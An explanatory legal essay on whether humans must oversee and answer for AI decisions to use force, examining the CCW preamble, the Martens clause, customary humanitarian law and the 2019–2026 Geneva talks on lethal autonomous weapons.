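# Human responsibility for AI decisions to use force: the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, customary law and satellites that judge threats

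## What does the principle say?

Human responsibility for the use of force is the principle that people must oversee, and answer for, decisions to attack that involve artificial intelligence (AI). For example, when software on a satellite built to guard other satellites classifies an approaching object as hostile, the satellite can disable the object before anyone on the ground has looked at the data. The object might be a weapon or a civilian satellite correcting its orbit.

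A working group on space law raised the possibility of that mistake in the International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024). To help prevent it, the group listed principles that it attributed to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on particular kinds of weapon. One is the "Non-Delegation of Human Responsibility", which the group explains as maintaining human oversight over AI systems. The group gives its source as the preamble of the CCW, "reflecting customary IHL principles". Customary international humanitarian law (IHL) is the unwritten law of armed conflict.

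The principle's name and explanation do not quite match. If responsibility cannot pass to a machine, somebody must answer for what the machine did. Oversight, however, happens before or while the machine acts, and a government could accept the duty to answer while refusing to have an officer monitor every screen.

On 4 September 2026, the 128 parties to the CCW agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons and their use (Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026). In November, their Review Conference produced a mandate for two more years of work but no binding rules, the Turkish news outlet Anews reported.

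### The law of armed conflict and the CCW

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight, and it protects people who take no part in the fighting or have stopped. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation, promotes and helps develop this law. The ICRC's *What is IHL* distinguishes IHL from the law of the United Nations Charter, which governs whether a state may use force. A state lawfully defending itself must follow IHL just as its attacker must.

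Much of IHL is in treaties, above all the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, which was added in 1977 and covers international armed conflicts. The rule of distinction allows commanders to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if commanders expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, such as checking what the target is. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so these rules apply even to a weapon that its owner calls defensive.

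Treaties bind only the states that join them, and several major military powers, including the United States, have not joined Additional Protocol I. A rule can still bind those states through customary law. RULAC's *International humanitarian law* page, part of a Geneva Academy project that classifies armed conflicts, describes custom as unwritten rules that come from a general practice accepted as law and that bind every party to a conflict independently of treaties. A customary rule needs both a general practice and states' acceptance that the law requires it, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. If every navy kept a sailor beside its automatic guns only out of prudence, for example, that practice would not create a rule.

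The CCW is a framework treaty. According to UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the prohibitions and restrictions on particular weapons are in protocols annexed to the main text, and the parties can negotiate new ones. There are five so far:

- Protocol I, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect
- Protocol II, on mines and booby traps
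- Protocol III, on incendiary weapons
- Protocol IV, on blinding lasers
- Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war

States accept each protocol separately. In March 2025, UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* listed 121 states that had accepted the protocol on fragments and 99 that had accepted the protocol on explosive remnants. A sentence in the CCW's preamble therefore has a very different legal effect from a prohibition in one of its protocols, even though people cite both as "the CCW".

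No protocol to the Convention deals with autonomous weapons. The parties began discussing them informally in 2014 and since 2017 have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The GGE decides by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

### When a weapon is autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. To engage a target means to apply force to it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2026 position paper, describes how this works. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or radar signals, and its software compares the readings with a target profile, a general description of a kind of target. A match triggers the strike. The person who activated the weapon knows the profile but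 cannot know in advance exactly what, when or where the weapon will strike.

A weapon can meet this definition without AI. A landmine does, because its profile is weight on a plate. A missile that steers itself towards a target someone has picked does not meet the definition, however much of its behaviour is automatic. Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry AI that takes over for the last 500 metres of the approach, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The ICRC would not count such a drone as an autonomous weapon if a pilot has already chosen the target and the software only keeps the drone locked on to it.

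There was no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapon systems when Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac mapped the legal debate for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021). The GGE has since agreed on a working characterisation. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026, the Chair explained that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for. The Chair also addressed the borderline case of a weapon whose users give it a group of targets. If the people planning the attack have identified a particular formation, they have determined the targets. If they have named only a class of objects and the system works out which of them to strike, it still counts as autonomous.

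A decision-support system informs or recommends a decision to use force but does not itself apply force. The ICRC leaves such systems outside its analysis of autonomous weapons. The difference can be small, because the same software can classify an approaching object as hostile, which is a threat judgement, in either kind of system. The guard satellite's software is supporting a decision if the result goes to a controller who decides what to do, but the satellite is an autonomous weapon if the result releases the weapon.

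Soldiers and engineers often describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the cycle that runs from detecting a target to striking it. With a human in the loop, the weapon strikes only what a person has selected. A human on the loop watches the weapon select and strike targets, and can stop it. When the human is out of the loop, the weapon completes the cycle and nobody can intervene.

These phrases are useful but imprecise. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) uses "human in the loop" for weapons that engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This includes fire-and-forget missiles and allows one human choice to cover several strikes. The International Institute of Space Law working group uses the phrase more broadly, to mean human supervision through the whole life of the technology. The group also observes that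 states disagree about "meaningful human control", another common phrase. One state might read it as requiring a human in the loop, while another might think that responsible programming is enough.

### Three claims under one name

Much of the confusion goes away once we separate three claims that people make in the name of human responsibility.

The responsibility claim is that states and people remain legally answerable for what a weapon does, because a machine cannot be. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft of the elements that the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) was negotiating, says that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The claim does not settle who or what picks the target, but it has some bearing on design. Boulanin and colleagues point out that nobody can assign responsibility for a strike if investigators cannot trace the weapon's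 operation back to the people behind it.

The judgement claim is that a human must make the legal assessments that IHL requires before and during an attack. The ICRC is its leading advocate. In its view, people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful, and these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Whether IHL requires this depends on how one reads it, and Boulanin and colleagues describe two readings. On the first, IHL regulates only effects, so an army may use any mixture of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. On the second, IHL also requires people to do some of the evaluating. Someone who holds the first reading can accept the responsibility claim in full and still reject the judgement claim.

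The final-decision claim is that a human must make or approve each decision to use force. This goes further than the ICRC's position. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, but would permit others under human supervision and within strict limits on targets, area and duration. Some states reject the claim. Turkey's delegate told the GGE in September 2026 that references to control and human judgement should not "be read as requiring constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use.

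A ship's defensive gun shows how the claims differ. Many warships carry a close-in weapon system, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles in the last seconds before they hit. There may be no time for a person to approve each shot, so the gun has an automatic mode. Suppose a captain on the open sea has checked that no civilian aircraft is near, knows that the gun fires only at objects with the speed and course of an incoming missile, and switches on the automatic mode. An operator watches the display and can halt the gun. Ten minutes later, the gun destroys a missile.

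The captain and the state answer for that shot, so it meets the responsibility claim. It also meets the judgement claim, at least as the ICRC understands it, because the captain assessed in advance everything the gun could hit in that place and period, and someone kept watch in case the situation changed. It does not meet the final-decision claim, because nobody approved the shot. The operator could have stopped the gun, but letting a shot happen is different from deciding to fire it, especially when there are only a few seconds to object.

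Suppose the ship were instead in a busy strait beneath an air route, and the captain switched the gun on without asking what else might be flying there. The captain would still be answerable, perhaps in court, but would not have made the assessments that the judgement claim requires.

A system can also satisfy the final-decision claim with hardly any human judgement. An officer might have to press a key before each shot, with one second to decide and only a red dot on a screen to go on. The final-decision claim is therefore not simply a stricter version of the judgement claim.

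Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, objects to where the ICRC draws the line between these two claims. He argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that the duty to verify a target concerns the particular object under attack. When a commander activates an autonomous weapon, there is no particular object yet. The machine finds one later, and confirming that it is the right kind of target is part of the verification that the law requires. If humans had to make every legal determination themselves, Sari concludes, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a result that the ICRC does not accept. Sari would keep humans answerable for the assessment without requiring them to perform every part of it. The ICRC would limit the weapon so tightly that a person can assess all of its possible strikes beforehand. That seems reasonable for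 a gun that shoots at missiles over an empty sea, since a missile is a military objective by its nature. It is much harder for objects that are civilian or military depending on their use.

Each claim needs different evidence. The responsibility claim depends on whom the treaties bind and on the rules under which states and individuals answer for violations. The judgement claim depends on the wording of the rules on attack, on how armed forces interpret them, and on whether states accept that a person must do the assessing. The final-decision claim would need either a treaty rule that requires approval of each strike or a general practice of such approval that states accept as law. States have used automatic guns and mines for decades without anyone approving each shot or explosion, which is evidence against such a practice.

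## Is the principle in the preamble of the CCW?

The principle is not in the preamble. The governments that negotiated the CCW in 1979 and 1980 wrote nothing there about human oversight, who decides to use force, or machines. They did include the Martens clause, which protects people in situations that no treaty covers. Campaigners have used it to argue that machines may not decide to kill, and their argument deserves more attention than the citation of the preamble.

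### Checking the citation

The International Institute of Space Law working group lists seven "principles of the CCW", each with a treaty reference. The Institute's president writes in the foreword that the study is not a formal position paper, so the list represents only its authors' views. Readers can check the references against the ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), which contains the treaty and all five protocols.

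| Principle in the list | Provision cited | What is there |
|---|---|---|
| IHL applies to lethal autonomous weapons | Protocol I, Article 1 | No such article: Protocol I is one sentence on fragments |
| Non-delegation of human responsibility | Preamble | Nothing on the subject |
| Accountability for the use of force | Protocol I, Article 36 | No such article |
| Weapons reviews before deployment | CCW, Article 36 | No such article: the Convention ends at Article 11 |
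| Safeguards, including cybersecurity | Protocol V, Article 3 | Clearing explosive remnants of war |
| Risk assessment during development | Protocol V, Article 9 | Voluntary steps to leave fewer explosive remnants |
| No harm to civilian research | Protocol III, Article 2 | Protection of civilians from incendiary weapons |

None of the references supports the principle beside it. Article 9 of Protocol V comes closest, since an annex recommends that states test munitions under a range of conditions, but the purpose is to reduce the number of unexploded shells. Article 36 belongs to another treaty, Additional Protocol I, and obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. The group seems to have confused that treaty with the CCW's own Protocol I.

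The label probably comes from the GGE. In December 2018 the United Nations magazine *UN Chronicle* published *The Role of the United Nations in Addressing Emerging Technologies*, by the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill. The article summarises ten principles that the GGE worked out that year while Gill chaired it. The second is "non-delegation of human responsibility". The other six principles in the space lawyers' list also appear in Gill's, in the same order and in similar words. The working group does not cite Gill, so the connection is an inference, but coincidence is unlikely. The group also quotes the GGE's 2019 report, with a correct reference, a page after its own list.

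The principle comes from the GGE's non-binding conclusions, but the working group attributed it to a treaty almost forty years older. A reader who trusts the citation will wrongly believe that 128 states accepted the principle when they joined the Convention.

### The twelve recitals

The paragraphs of a preamble are called recitals. The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) has twelve, in which the parties make these points:

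1. States must refrain from the threat or use of force against one another, as the UN Charter requires.
2. The civilian population has protection against the effects of hostilities.
3. Parties to a conflict do not have an unlimited choice of weapons and methods, and may not use any that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.
4. They may not use methods or weapons that they intend or expect to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.
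5. Where no treaty applies, civilians and combatants remain under the protection of principles that derive from custom, humanity and public conscience. This is the Martens clause.
6. The parties want to contribute to détente, an end to the arms race and confidence between states.
7. Every effort towards general disarmament under international control is important.
8. States need to keep codifying and developing the law of armed conflict.
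9. The parties wish to restrict certain conventional weapons further, and believe that success will help talks on ending their production and spread.
10. All states should join, especially the militarily significant ones.
11. The UN General Assembly and the UN Disarmament Commission may examine whether to broaden the restrictions.
12. The Committee on Disarmament may consider further measures.

These recitals mention "control" only in reference to international control of disarmament, and they do not mention "responsibility". *The Conventional Weapons Convention* (2017), an article on the treaty's legal principles, identifies four of the twelve recitals as stating the principles behind the treaty's prohibitions. These include the second and third recitals, which both concern what a weapon does to people, so an army could satisfy those two whether a person or a computer chose the target.

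The rules on mines come closer to the principle. Protocol II, as amended in 1996, makes each party "responsible for all mines, booby-traps, and other devices employed by it" and requires it to clear or maintain them. Because the duty to clear follows in the same sentence, "responsible" may mean looking after the mines more than answering in court for the people they kill. The Protocol also requires a form of human oversight. If hand-laid anti-personnel mines cannot destroy or deactivate themselves, soldiers must normally fence, mark and monitor the area to keep civilians out.

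These duties cover only mines and similar devices, but they show how the CCW's parties dealt with a weapon that selects its own victims. The parties made the state responsible for it and sometimes required soldiers to watch over it, but they did not require a person to approve each explosion. The preamble of the same treaty is therefore unlikely to contain that requirement.

### What a preamble can do in law

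Under Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble. If two states disagree about how much the duty to take "feasible precautions" with mines requires, the recital on protecting civilians is a reason to prefer the stricter reading.

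A preamble can help to interpret a disputed rule, but the CCW has no rule on who must decide to use force. The eleven articles of its main text mostly deal with matters such as joining, amending and leaving the treaty. The closest they come to the conduct of soldiers is a duty to teach the Convention in military training. The preamble cannot supply the missing rule. Even Human Rights Watch, which relies heavily on the Martens clause, accepts that a preamble "does not establish binding rules".

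A recital can record a duty that binds states for some other reason, as the first recital of the CCW does when it recalls the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. The working group may have meant something similar when it wrote that the preamble reflects customary principles. If the parties had written a recital on human responsibility in 1980, it would be some evidence that they already regarded the principle as law. They did not, so the preamble adds nothing to any proof of custom that exists elsewhere. If the principle were customary, it would not have to be in the preamble to bind states, because Article 2 of the Convention leaves their other obligations under IHL intact.

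Principles in preambles have sometimes strongly influenced later law. According to a United Nations account of the law on weapons, the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 matters historically for more than its ban on certain explosive projectiles. In its preamble, governments declared that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that weapons which uselessly aggravate suffering go beyond that aim. States later wrote this idea into binding rules, including the CCW's own rules on mines. A principle in a preamble can therefore become law, but states have to make it binding.

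### The Martens clause

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments disagreed about civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. Ticehurst (1997) recounts in *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* that the large military powers wanted to treat them as irregular fighters whom an occupier could execute, while smaller states wanted them to count as lawful combatants. The Russian delegate, Fyodor Fyodorovich Martens, read out a declaration that allowed the conference to go ahead. Under it, until states issued a more complete code, people would remain protected by principles that came from custom, "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience". *The origins, causes and enduring significance of the Martens Clause* describes the declaration as a spontaneous compromise.

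Negotiators have reused the clause ever since. In the Geneva Conventions of 1949, they put it in the articles on withdrawal so that a state could not escape all legal limits by leaving. In 1977, they moved it from the draft preamble of Additional Protocol I into Article 1, making it an operative provision. The CCW's drafters put it back in a preamble three years later. This placement does not weaken the clause much, because it is widely regarded as customary law in its own right, and the ICRC's *Martens Clause* also treats it as such. Lawyers dispute its effect and hold three main views.

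Some read the principle as a reminder that customary law still applies to matters a treaty does not cover. The United Kingdom took this view before the International Court of Justice in the 1990s. It accepted that nuclear weapons were not lawful just because no treaty banned them, but insisted that anyone who called them unlawful had to point to a customary rule against them. On a slightly stronger reading, a gap in the rules does not imply that states may do as they like.

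On another view, the clause is an aid to interpretation. The best-known defender of this view was the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, who examined the clause's history in a 2000 article. He thought Martens had devised it largely to get round a diplomatic deadlock, and did not find that states or courts had since treated humanity and conscience as independent sources of law. But he thought that when a rule of IHL is in doubt, the clause should lead an interpreter to choose the meaning that fits humanity and public conscience. He also thought the clause may lower the amount of state practice needed to prove a customary rule of IHL, provided that states strongly accept the rule as law.

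The most ambitious reading treats humanity and public conscience as independent sources of law, so that a weapon could be unlawful just because it offends against them. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen defended this reading in the nuclear weapons case. He argued that a clause which only reminded states of rules found elsewhere would not regulate their conduct. He also pointed out that the Belgian delegate in 1899 had objected to parts of the draft but voted for them once the conference adopted Martens' declaration, presumably because the declaration gave some real protection. The wording also supports this reading, since it lists humanity and conscience alongside custom, which is certainly a source of law.

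The Court gave its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons in July 1996. The judges treated the clause as customary and called it "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology", but did not choose between the readings. They found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons in treaties or custom. They held, by the president's casting vote, that using such weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but that they could not decide whether it would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence. Judge Shahabuddeen dissented.

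That outcome is hard to reconcile with the independent-source reading. Few weapons offend humanity and public conscience more than nuclear weapons do, and the General Assembly had condemned nuclear war in 1983 as "contrary to human conscience and reason". If those standards could prohibit a weapon without custom or a treaty, the Court had an unusually clear opportunity to say so. But it did not reject the reading, so the question remains open.

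### The argument from humanity

In 2018, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic made the fullest case against autonomous weapons under the clause. Because the clause covers only cases that treaties do not, they first had to show that it applies. They argued that existing treaties apply to autonomous weapons only in general terms and that the treaties' drafters could not have foreseen such weapons. A government could answer that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already cover every weapon. That reply has some force, but those rules do not expressly settle whether a human must apply them, so there is arguably a gap on that narrower question.

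The two organisations then divide the principles of humanity into humane treatment and respect for life and dignity. They argue that treating an enemy humanely takes compassion, which a machine does not feel, and legal and ethical judgement to find the least harmful course. Respect for life takes the same judgement, along with the reluctance to kill that most people have and a machine lacks. In their view, dignity depends on how the decision to kill is made. A machine cannot understand what a life is worth, so its target dies without anyone having considered that person's life. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, said the people targeted become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons".

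The arguments about judgement depend partly on what software can do. Human Rights Watch wrote of machines that follow "pre-programmed algorithms" and cannot cope with complex situations, which describes current AI poorly. A military could argue that a machine without fear or anger will sometimes kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier. If humanity means less suffering, the clause might support using the machine. The dignity argument does not depend on how well the machine performs, because its supporters would object even to one that never hit the wrong person.

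Ticehurst's account of humanity leaves less room for dignity. He takes the principles of humanity to forbid force that is unnecessary for a definite military advantage, which the law already forbids under the doctrine of military necessity. He quotes the Swiss jurist Jean Pictet, who held that capturing an enemy is better than wounding him, and wounding him better than killing him. Human Rights Watch uses the same formula to explain compassion. But the formula ranks outcomes, so a machine that disabled its targets without killing them would do well by it, even though no human had decided anything. A rule about who decides requires adding dignity to the older idea of humanity, which governments have not clearly agreed to do under the Martens clause. A later Human Rights Watch report also draws on human rights law, which gives the argument a basis beyond the clause.

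The argument is also weaker when the target is an object. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* connects the loss of human agency with the dignity of the combatants under attack and of the civilians it puts at risk. The ICRC (2018) acknowledged, however, that the worry is most acute for weapons that target people directly. An uncrewed satellite has no dignity, though people on the ground may depend on it for navigation or emergency calls. Their safety is a strong reason to require care, but taking care does not obviously require a human to make the decision.

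### Measuring public conscience

Human Rights Watch looks for public conscience in the opinions of the public and of governments. Its report brings together four surveys:

- In 2013, 55 per cent of Americans opposed the trend towards using fully autonomous weapons. Among active-duty military personnel, 73 per cent did.
- In 2015, 56 per cent of more than 1,000 people from 54 countries opposed developing and using them.
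- In 2017, 56 per cent of 11,500 people in 25 countries opposed their use.
- In 2018, 60 per cent of about 1,000 Belgians wanted their country to support efforts towards a ban, and 23 per cent disagreed.

The majorities are consistent but modest for something the clause calls a dictate. In the 2015 survey, 34 per cent of respondents rejected the weapons because humans should always make life-and-death decisions. Others worried about reliability, proliferation or accountability. Someone whose only concern is reliability might accept a machine that had proved reliable in tests, so the 56 per cent do not all support the final-decision claim. Human Rights Watch itself warns that question wording can affect the answers and that people may answer without much moral reflection.

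It therefore gives more weight to people who have studied the subject. By the middle of 2018, more than 3,500 scientists had signed an open letter calling for a ban, and over 160 religious leaders had signed a separate declaration. Many informed people therefore have strong moral objections, but the signatures don't establish what informed people think in general, because nobody collected signatures from those who disagreed. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross told governments that scientists and engineers who develop such systems "have themselves raised the alarm", according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026).

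Shahabuddeen had a stricter test for the nuclear case. He thought a court should rely only on authoritative sources, such as General Assembly resolutions. The British lawyer Christopher Greenwood doubted that any test would work and called public conscience "too vague a concept" to be the basis of a separate rule. Ticehurst disagreed. He argued that if only treaties and custom count, the states that own a weapon can prevent the law from ever prohibiting it, while public conscience gives everyone else a say. That is a good reason to want the clause to have this power, but it does not show that states have given it any.

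Governments' statements are probably the best evidence, and they are mixed. By April 2018, 26 states had called for a pre-emptive ban and more than 100 wanted a legally binding instrument. The African Group of states said that it was "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant" to let machines decide who lives or dies. The United States had answered such arguments in 2015 by saying that the clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon", but it accepted humanity and conscience as a useful framework for the moral debate.

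Human Rights Watch counts general support for human control as support for banning weapons without it. That overstates the agreement, because governments mean different things by "control". And some states that call for a new treaty may believe that current law does not yet forbid what they oppose.

The CCW's ban on blinding lasers followed a similar course. At an expert meeting in 1991, the ICRC lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck urged that the Martens clause criteria should weigh heavily in decisions to restrict particular weapons. The ICRC later campaigned with photographs of soldiers blinded by poison gas in the First World War. In 1995 the parties adopted Protocol IV, which banned the lasers before any army had made them a normal part of war. Appeals to humanity and public conscience persuaded governments to legislate, but the clear prohibition came from the Protocol. Human Rights Watch also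 concludes its argument by calling for a treaty, and the ICRC (2025) still recommends new binding rules.

### Whether the clause can prohibit anything by itself

Lawyers distinguish primary rules, such as a ban on poison, which tell people what they may and may not do, from secondary rules, which govern how to find, interpret or make primary rules. In Articles of War's *Study 2.0 Featuring the Martens Clause*, Paulina Rob, a researcher at the University of Cologne, argues that the Martens clause is secondary on every main reading, whether it confirms that custom survives, guides interpretation or points to another source of law. This answers Shahabuddeen's worry that a mere reminder would have no legal content, since a rule about interpretation does have legal content. But anyone who wants a prohibition must still derive it from something else.

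The claim that humans are responsible for AI decisions to use force hardly depends on the Martens Clause in the CCW's preamble. Even if the clause is only a reminder that other law still applies, it rules out the excuse that autonomous weapons are too new for any law to cover. It does not identify who is responsible for a strike, which depends on the rules on state and individual responsibility.

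The clause supports the judgement claim if one accepts Cassese's approach. The rules on attack require assessments, but their wording may leave doubt about whether a person has to make them. If it does, humanity and public conscience are reasons to read the rules as requiring a person, especially when the targets are people. Someone who thinks that the rules are already clear, or that humanity simply means fewer deaths, can reject this conclusion.

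The claim that a human must make the final decision to use force would require reading the Martens clause as an independent source of law, which no court has clearly done, and proving that public conscience demands human approval of every strike. The surveys did not ask about approval of every strike, and not all the states that speak of human control mean that by it. The claim would also rule out automatic missile defences, which the dignity argument was not designed to cover.

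## What have states agreed in Geneva since 2019?

Since 2019 the parties to the CCW have agreed by consensus, though only in non-binding documents, that people remain responsible when they use autonomous weapons and that complying with international humanitarian law takes human judgement. They have never agreed that a person must approve each strike. In the last week of negotiations, in September 2026, they loosened the wording on human control.

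### The 2019 Guiding Principles

In 2018 the GGE drew up the ten principles that Gill summarised, and it added an eleventh the next year. The CCW parties endorsed all eleven in November 2019. Three of the principles deal with the role of people.

Under principle (b), "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", because accountability cannot pass to machines. States should consider this throughout a weapon's life cycle, from design to use.

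Principle (c), added in 2019, concerns human-machine interaction, a deliberately neutral term for whatever people do to direct, limit or supervise a weapon. The interaction may take various forms and happen at various stages, and it should ensure that any use of the weapon is lawful. How much interaction is needed depends on the setting and on what the weapon can do. A state could satisfy this principle by having an operator at a screen, or by programming the weapon carefully and choosing an empty area of sea in which to use it.

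Principle (d) requires accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, including by operating them within "a responsible chain of human command and control". This is the ordinary military chain, in which each officer answers to a superior. Officers in that chain can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets, just as they are for a minefield.

States wrote "must" in the principles on responsibility and accountability but only "should" in the one on human-machine interaction. The United States helped draft the principles and has cited them ever since, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

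The GGE's own 2019 conclusions went a little further. The experts agreed that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not machines". This establishes who owes the duties, but an army could still use a machine to carry out part of them. The experts also agreed that "human judgement is essential" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. This is the earliest agreed support for the judgement claim, though the experts did not specify what the human must judge or when.

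In its 2023 report, the GGE added practical measures. It called on states, when necessary, to limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation, and to train its operators. It also said that states must not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law. That prohibition changes little, since using such a weapon would be unlawful anyway. The limits matter more because they let a person control what a weapon may hit without choosing each target.

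Later that year, the parties gave the GGE a new mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (reprinted in United Nations, 2025). An element here is a passage that diplomats could later put into a treaty, a political declaration or a manual.

### How "human" lost its hold on "control"

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the work that followed, which took 30 days of formal meetings over three years. He used a "rolling text", a draft that he revised between rounds of debate. The version of 18 December 2025 contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". He proposed it as the way to ensure that weapons that find and attack targets without human intervention still comply with IHL, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, published during the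 March 2026 session.

"Context-appropriate" means that the amount of judgement and control varies with the circumstances. The captain with an automatic gun needs less of both on the open sea than in a strait beneath an air route. The word "human" in the phrase applies to both judgement and control.

None of this was agreed text. The draft began with a warning that no part of it had consensus until every part did. The Chair issued another version on 5 June 2026 and a draft final report on 7 July, according to UNODA. When delegates met for the last time on 31 August, the draft still put human judgement before control. That week the Chair proposed reversing the order to "control and human judgement".

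Delegates saw that this small change in wording mattered. A transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records an objection to the old phrase from Israel's delegate, who argued that treating human judgement and control as a single concept encourages people to read it as a demand for ongoing human control over the weapon while it operates. Israel said people can exercise judgement when they design the system, set its operating limits, plan the mission and decide to switch it on.

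The British delegate supported the new order for a different reason. Direct human control is only one of the ways armed forces control their weapons. A geofence, for instance, is a boundary in a drone's software that stops it from flying or firing outside a set area. An officer chooses the coordinates, but the software enforces the boundary once the drone is in the air. The United Kingdom wanted the text to cover measures like this and to keep human judgement as the basis for deciding which measures the law requires.

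Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human. Greece and Canada also preferred the old phrase but could accept the new one. Greece noted that the draft later made clear that humans exercise the control. Canada wanted to keep the part of the paragraph under which humans determine how much control a situation needs. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to link the word "human" to both terms.

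When presenting the final report a week later, the Chair spoke of a requirement of control and human judgement, applying "human" only to judgement. Human Rights Watch nevertheless described the outcome, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), as affirming that "human control and judgment are required". That paraphrase applies "human" to control as well, which its own delegation had failed to secure. It may be a fair reading of the paragraph as a whole, if the clarification that satisfied Greece survived. But Israel and the United Kingdom accepted the new phrase because it leaves room for control that no person is exercising at the time.

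Although delegations argued over word order, they agreed more than their speeches suggest. The ICRC told the meeting that IHL requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Canada likewise held that control may be direct or indirect, and may come before or during the attack.

States still disagreed about what should happen after a person has judged that an attack would be lawful. Ireland proposed that the people responsible should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the system's operation. Singapore's delegate replied that this seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. In air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, a person might have no chance to intervene meaningfully. New Zealand raised the opposite concern, shared by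 the ICRC, that a rule requiring only a judgement that the attack would be lawful could be satisfied even if the weapon then did something else.

Both concerns seem right. When a person can no longer influence a weapon, their earlier judgement has to have been sound, and that judgement becomes less reliable the longer the weapon runs. Singapore's example works because a missile attack lasts seconds, but the same reasoning would not justify a loitering weapon that searched a city for hours.

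### Which weapons the elements cover

The GGE adopted the 2026 elements by consensus, formally on 4 September, in document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. That afternoon the Chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for letting a meeting run past its deadline, and delegates finished in the early hours of 5 September.

Paragraph 25 characterises the weapons to which the elements apply. Earlier drafts described a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch mention only selecting and engaging. Including "identify" could matter because a government might argue that a weapon that merely reacts to heat or weight does not identify anything. In September 2025, delegations were already working on the opening definition and discussed new wording from the ICRC on the critical functions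 (Varella, *Make It or Break It*, 2025).

The final paragraph classifies a system by what it is capable of doing. Some delegations wanted a test based on the system's primary function, but the group did not adopt it. For example, a warship's crew might approve every shot of a gun that also has an automatic mode. Under a primary-function test, the navy could argue that the gun is crew-operated and that the elements do not apply to it. Under the capability test, the gun is covered because it could select and engage targets by itself.

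That characterisation is broad, which is an important success for those who wanted the elements to cover existing weapons. But it excludes systems that engage only targets that people have determined, and one subparagraph says it does not prejudge future understandings, so states may revise it when they write an instrument. The ICRC (2026) had asked states in August not to weaken the paragraph, since every other provision depends on it.

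### What control is supposed to consist of

Paragraph 36 turns control and human judgement into measures. When delegates debated them in the last week, the measures were still in draft. Those they discussed were of these kinds:

- **Limits on the weapon's task.** The people using the weapon can limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of the operation. The Chair linked the draft measures to the 2023 report, with additions to make them workable.
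- **Human authority over changes.** Only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters. A drone sent to destroy radars in one valley could not decide to look for trucks in the next.
- **A way to stop it.** The user can deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

The ICRC saw another measure, the first on the list, as mainly implementing human judgement, and the others as implementing control.

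Paragraph 36(d) appears to retain the rule on changing parameters. Just before adoption, Turkey stated for the record that this subparagraph does not preclude autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. Much depends on how broadly the human sets those parameters. A drone authorised to "protect itself" may attack something that nobody had in mind at launch, without any change to its mission. The same would be true of a satellite with a general permission to defend itself.

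Delegations also disagreed about how binding the measures were meant to be. Canada regarded them as options that depend on the situation, not as cumulative obligations. The ICRC held that all of them are necessary for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. It pointed out that they were already mild, since the draft set no maximum area or duration and in two places required only that a user *can* do something. Bangladesh similarly objected that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options.

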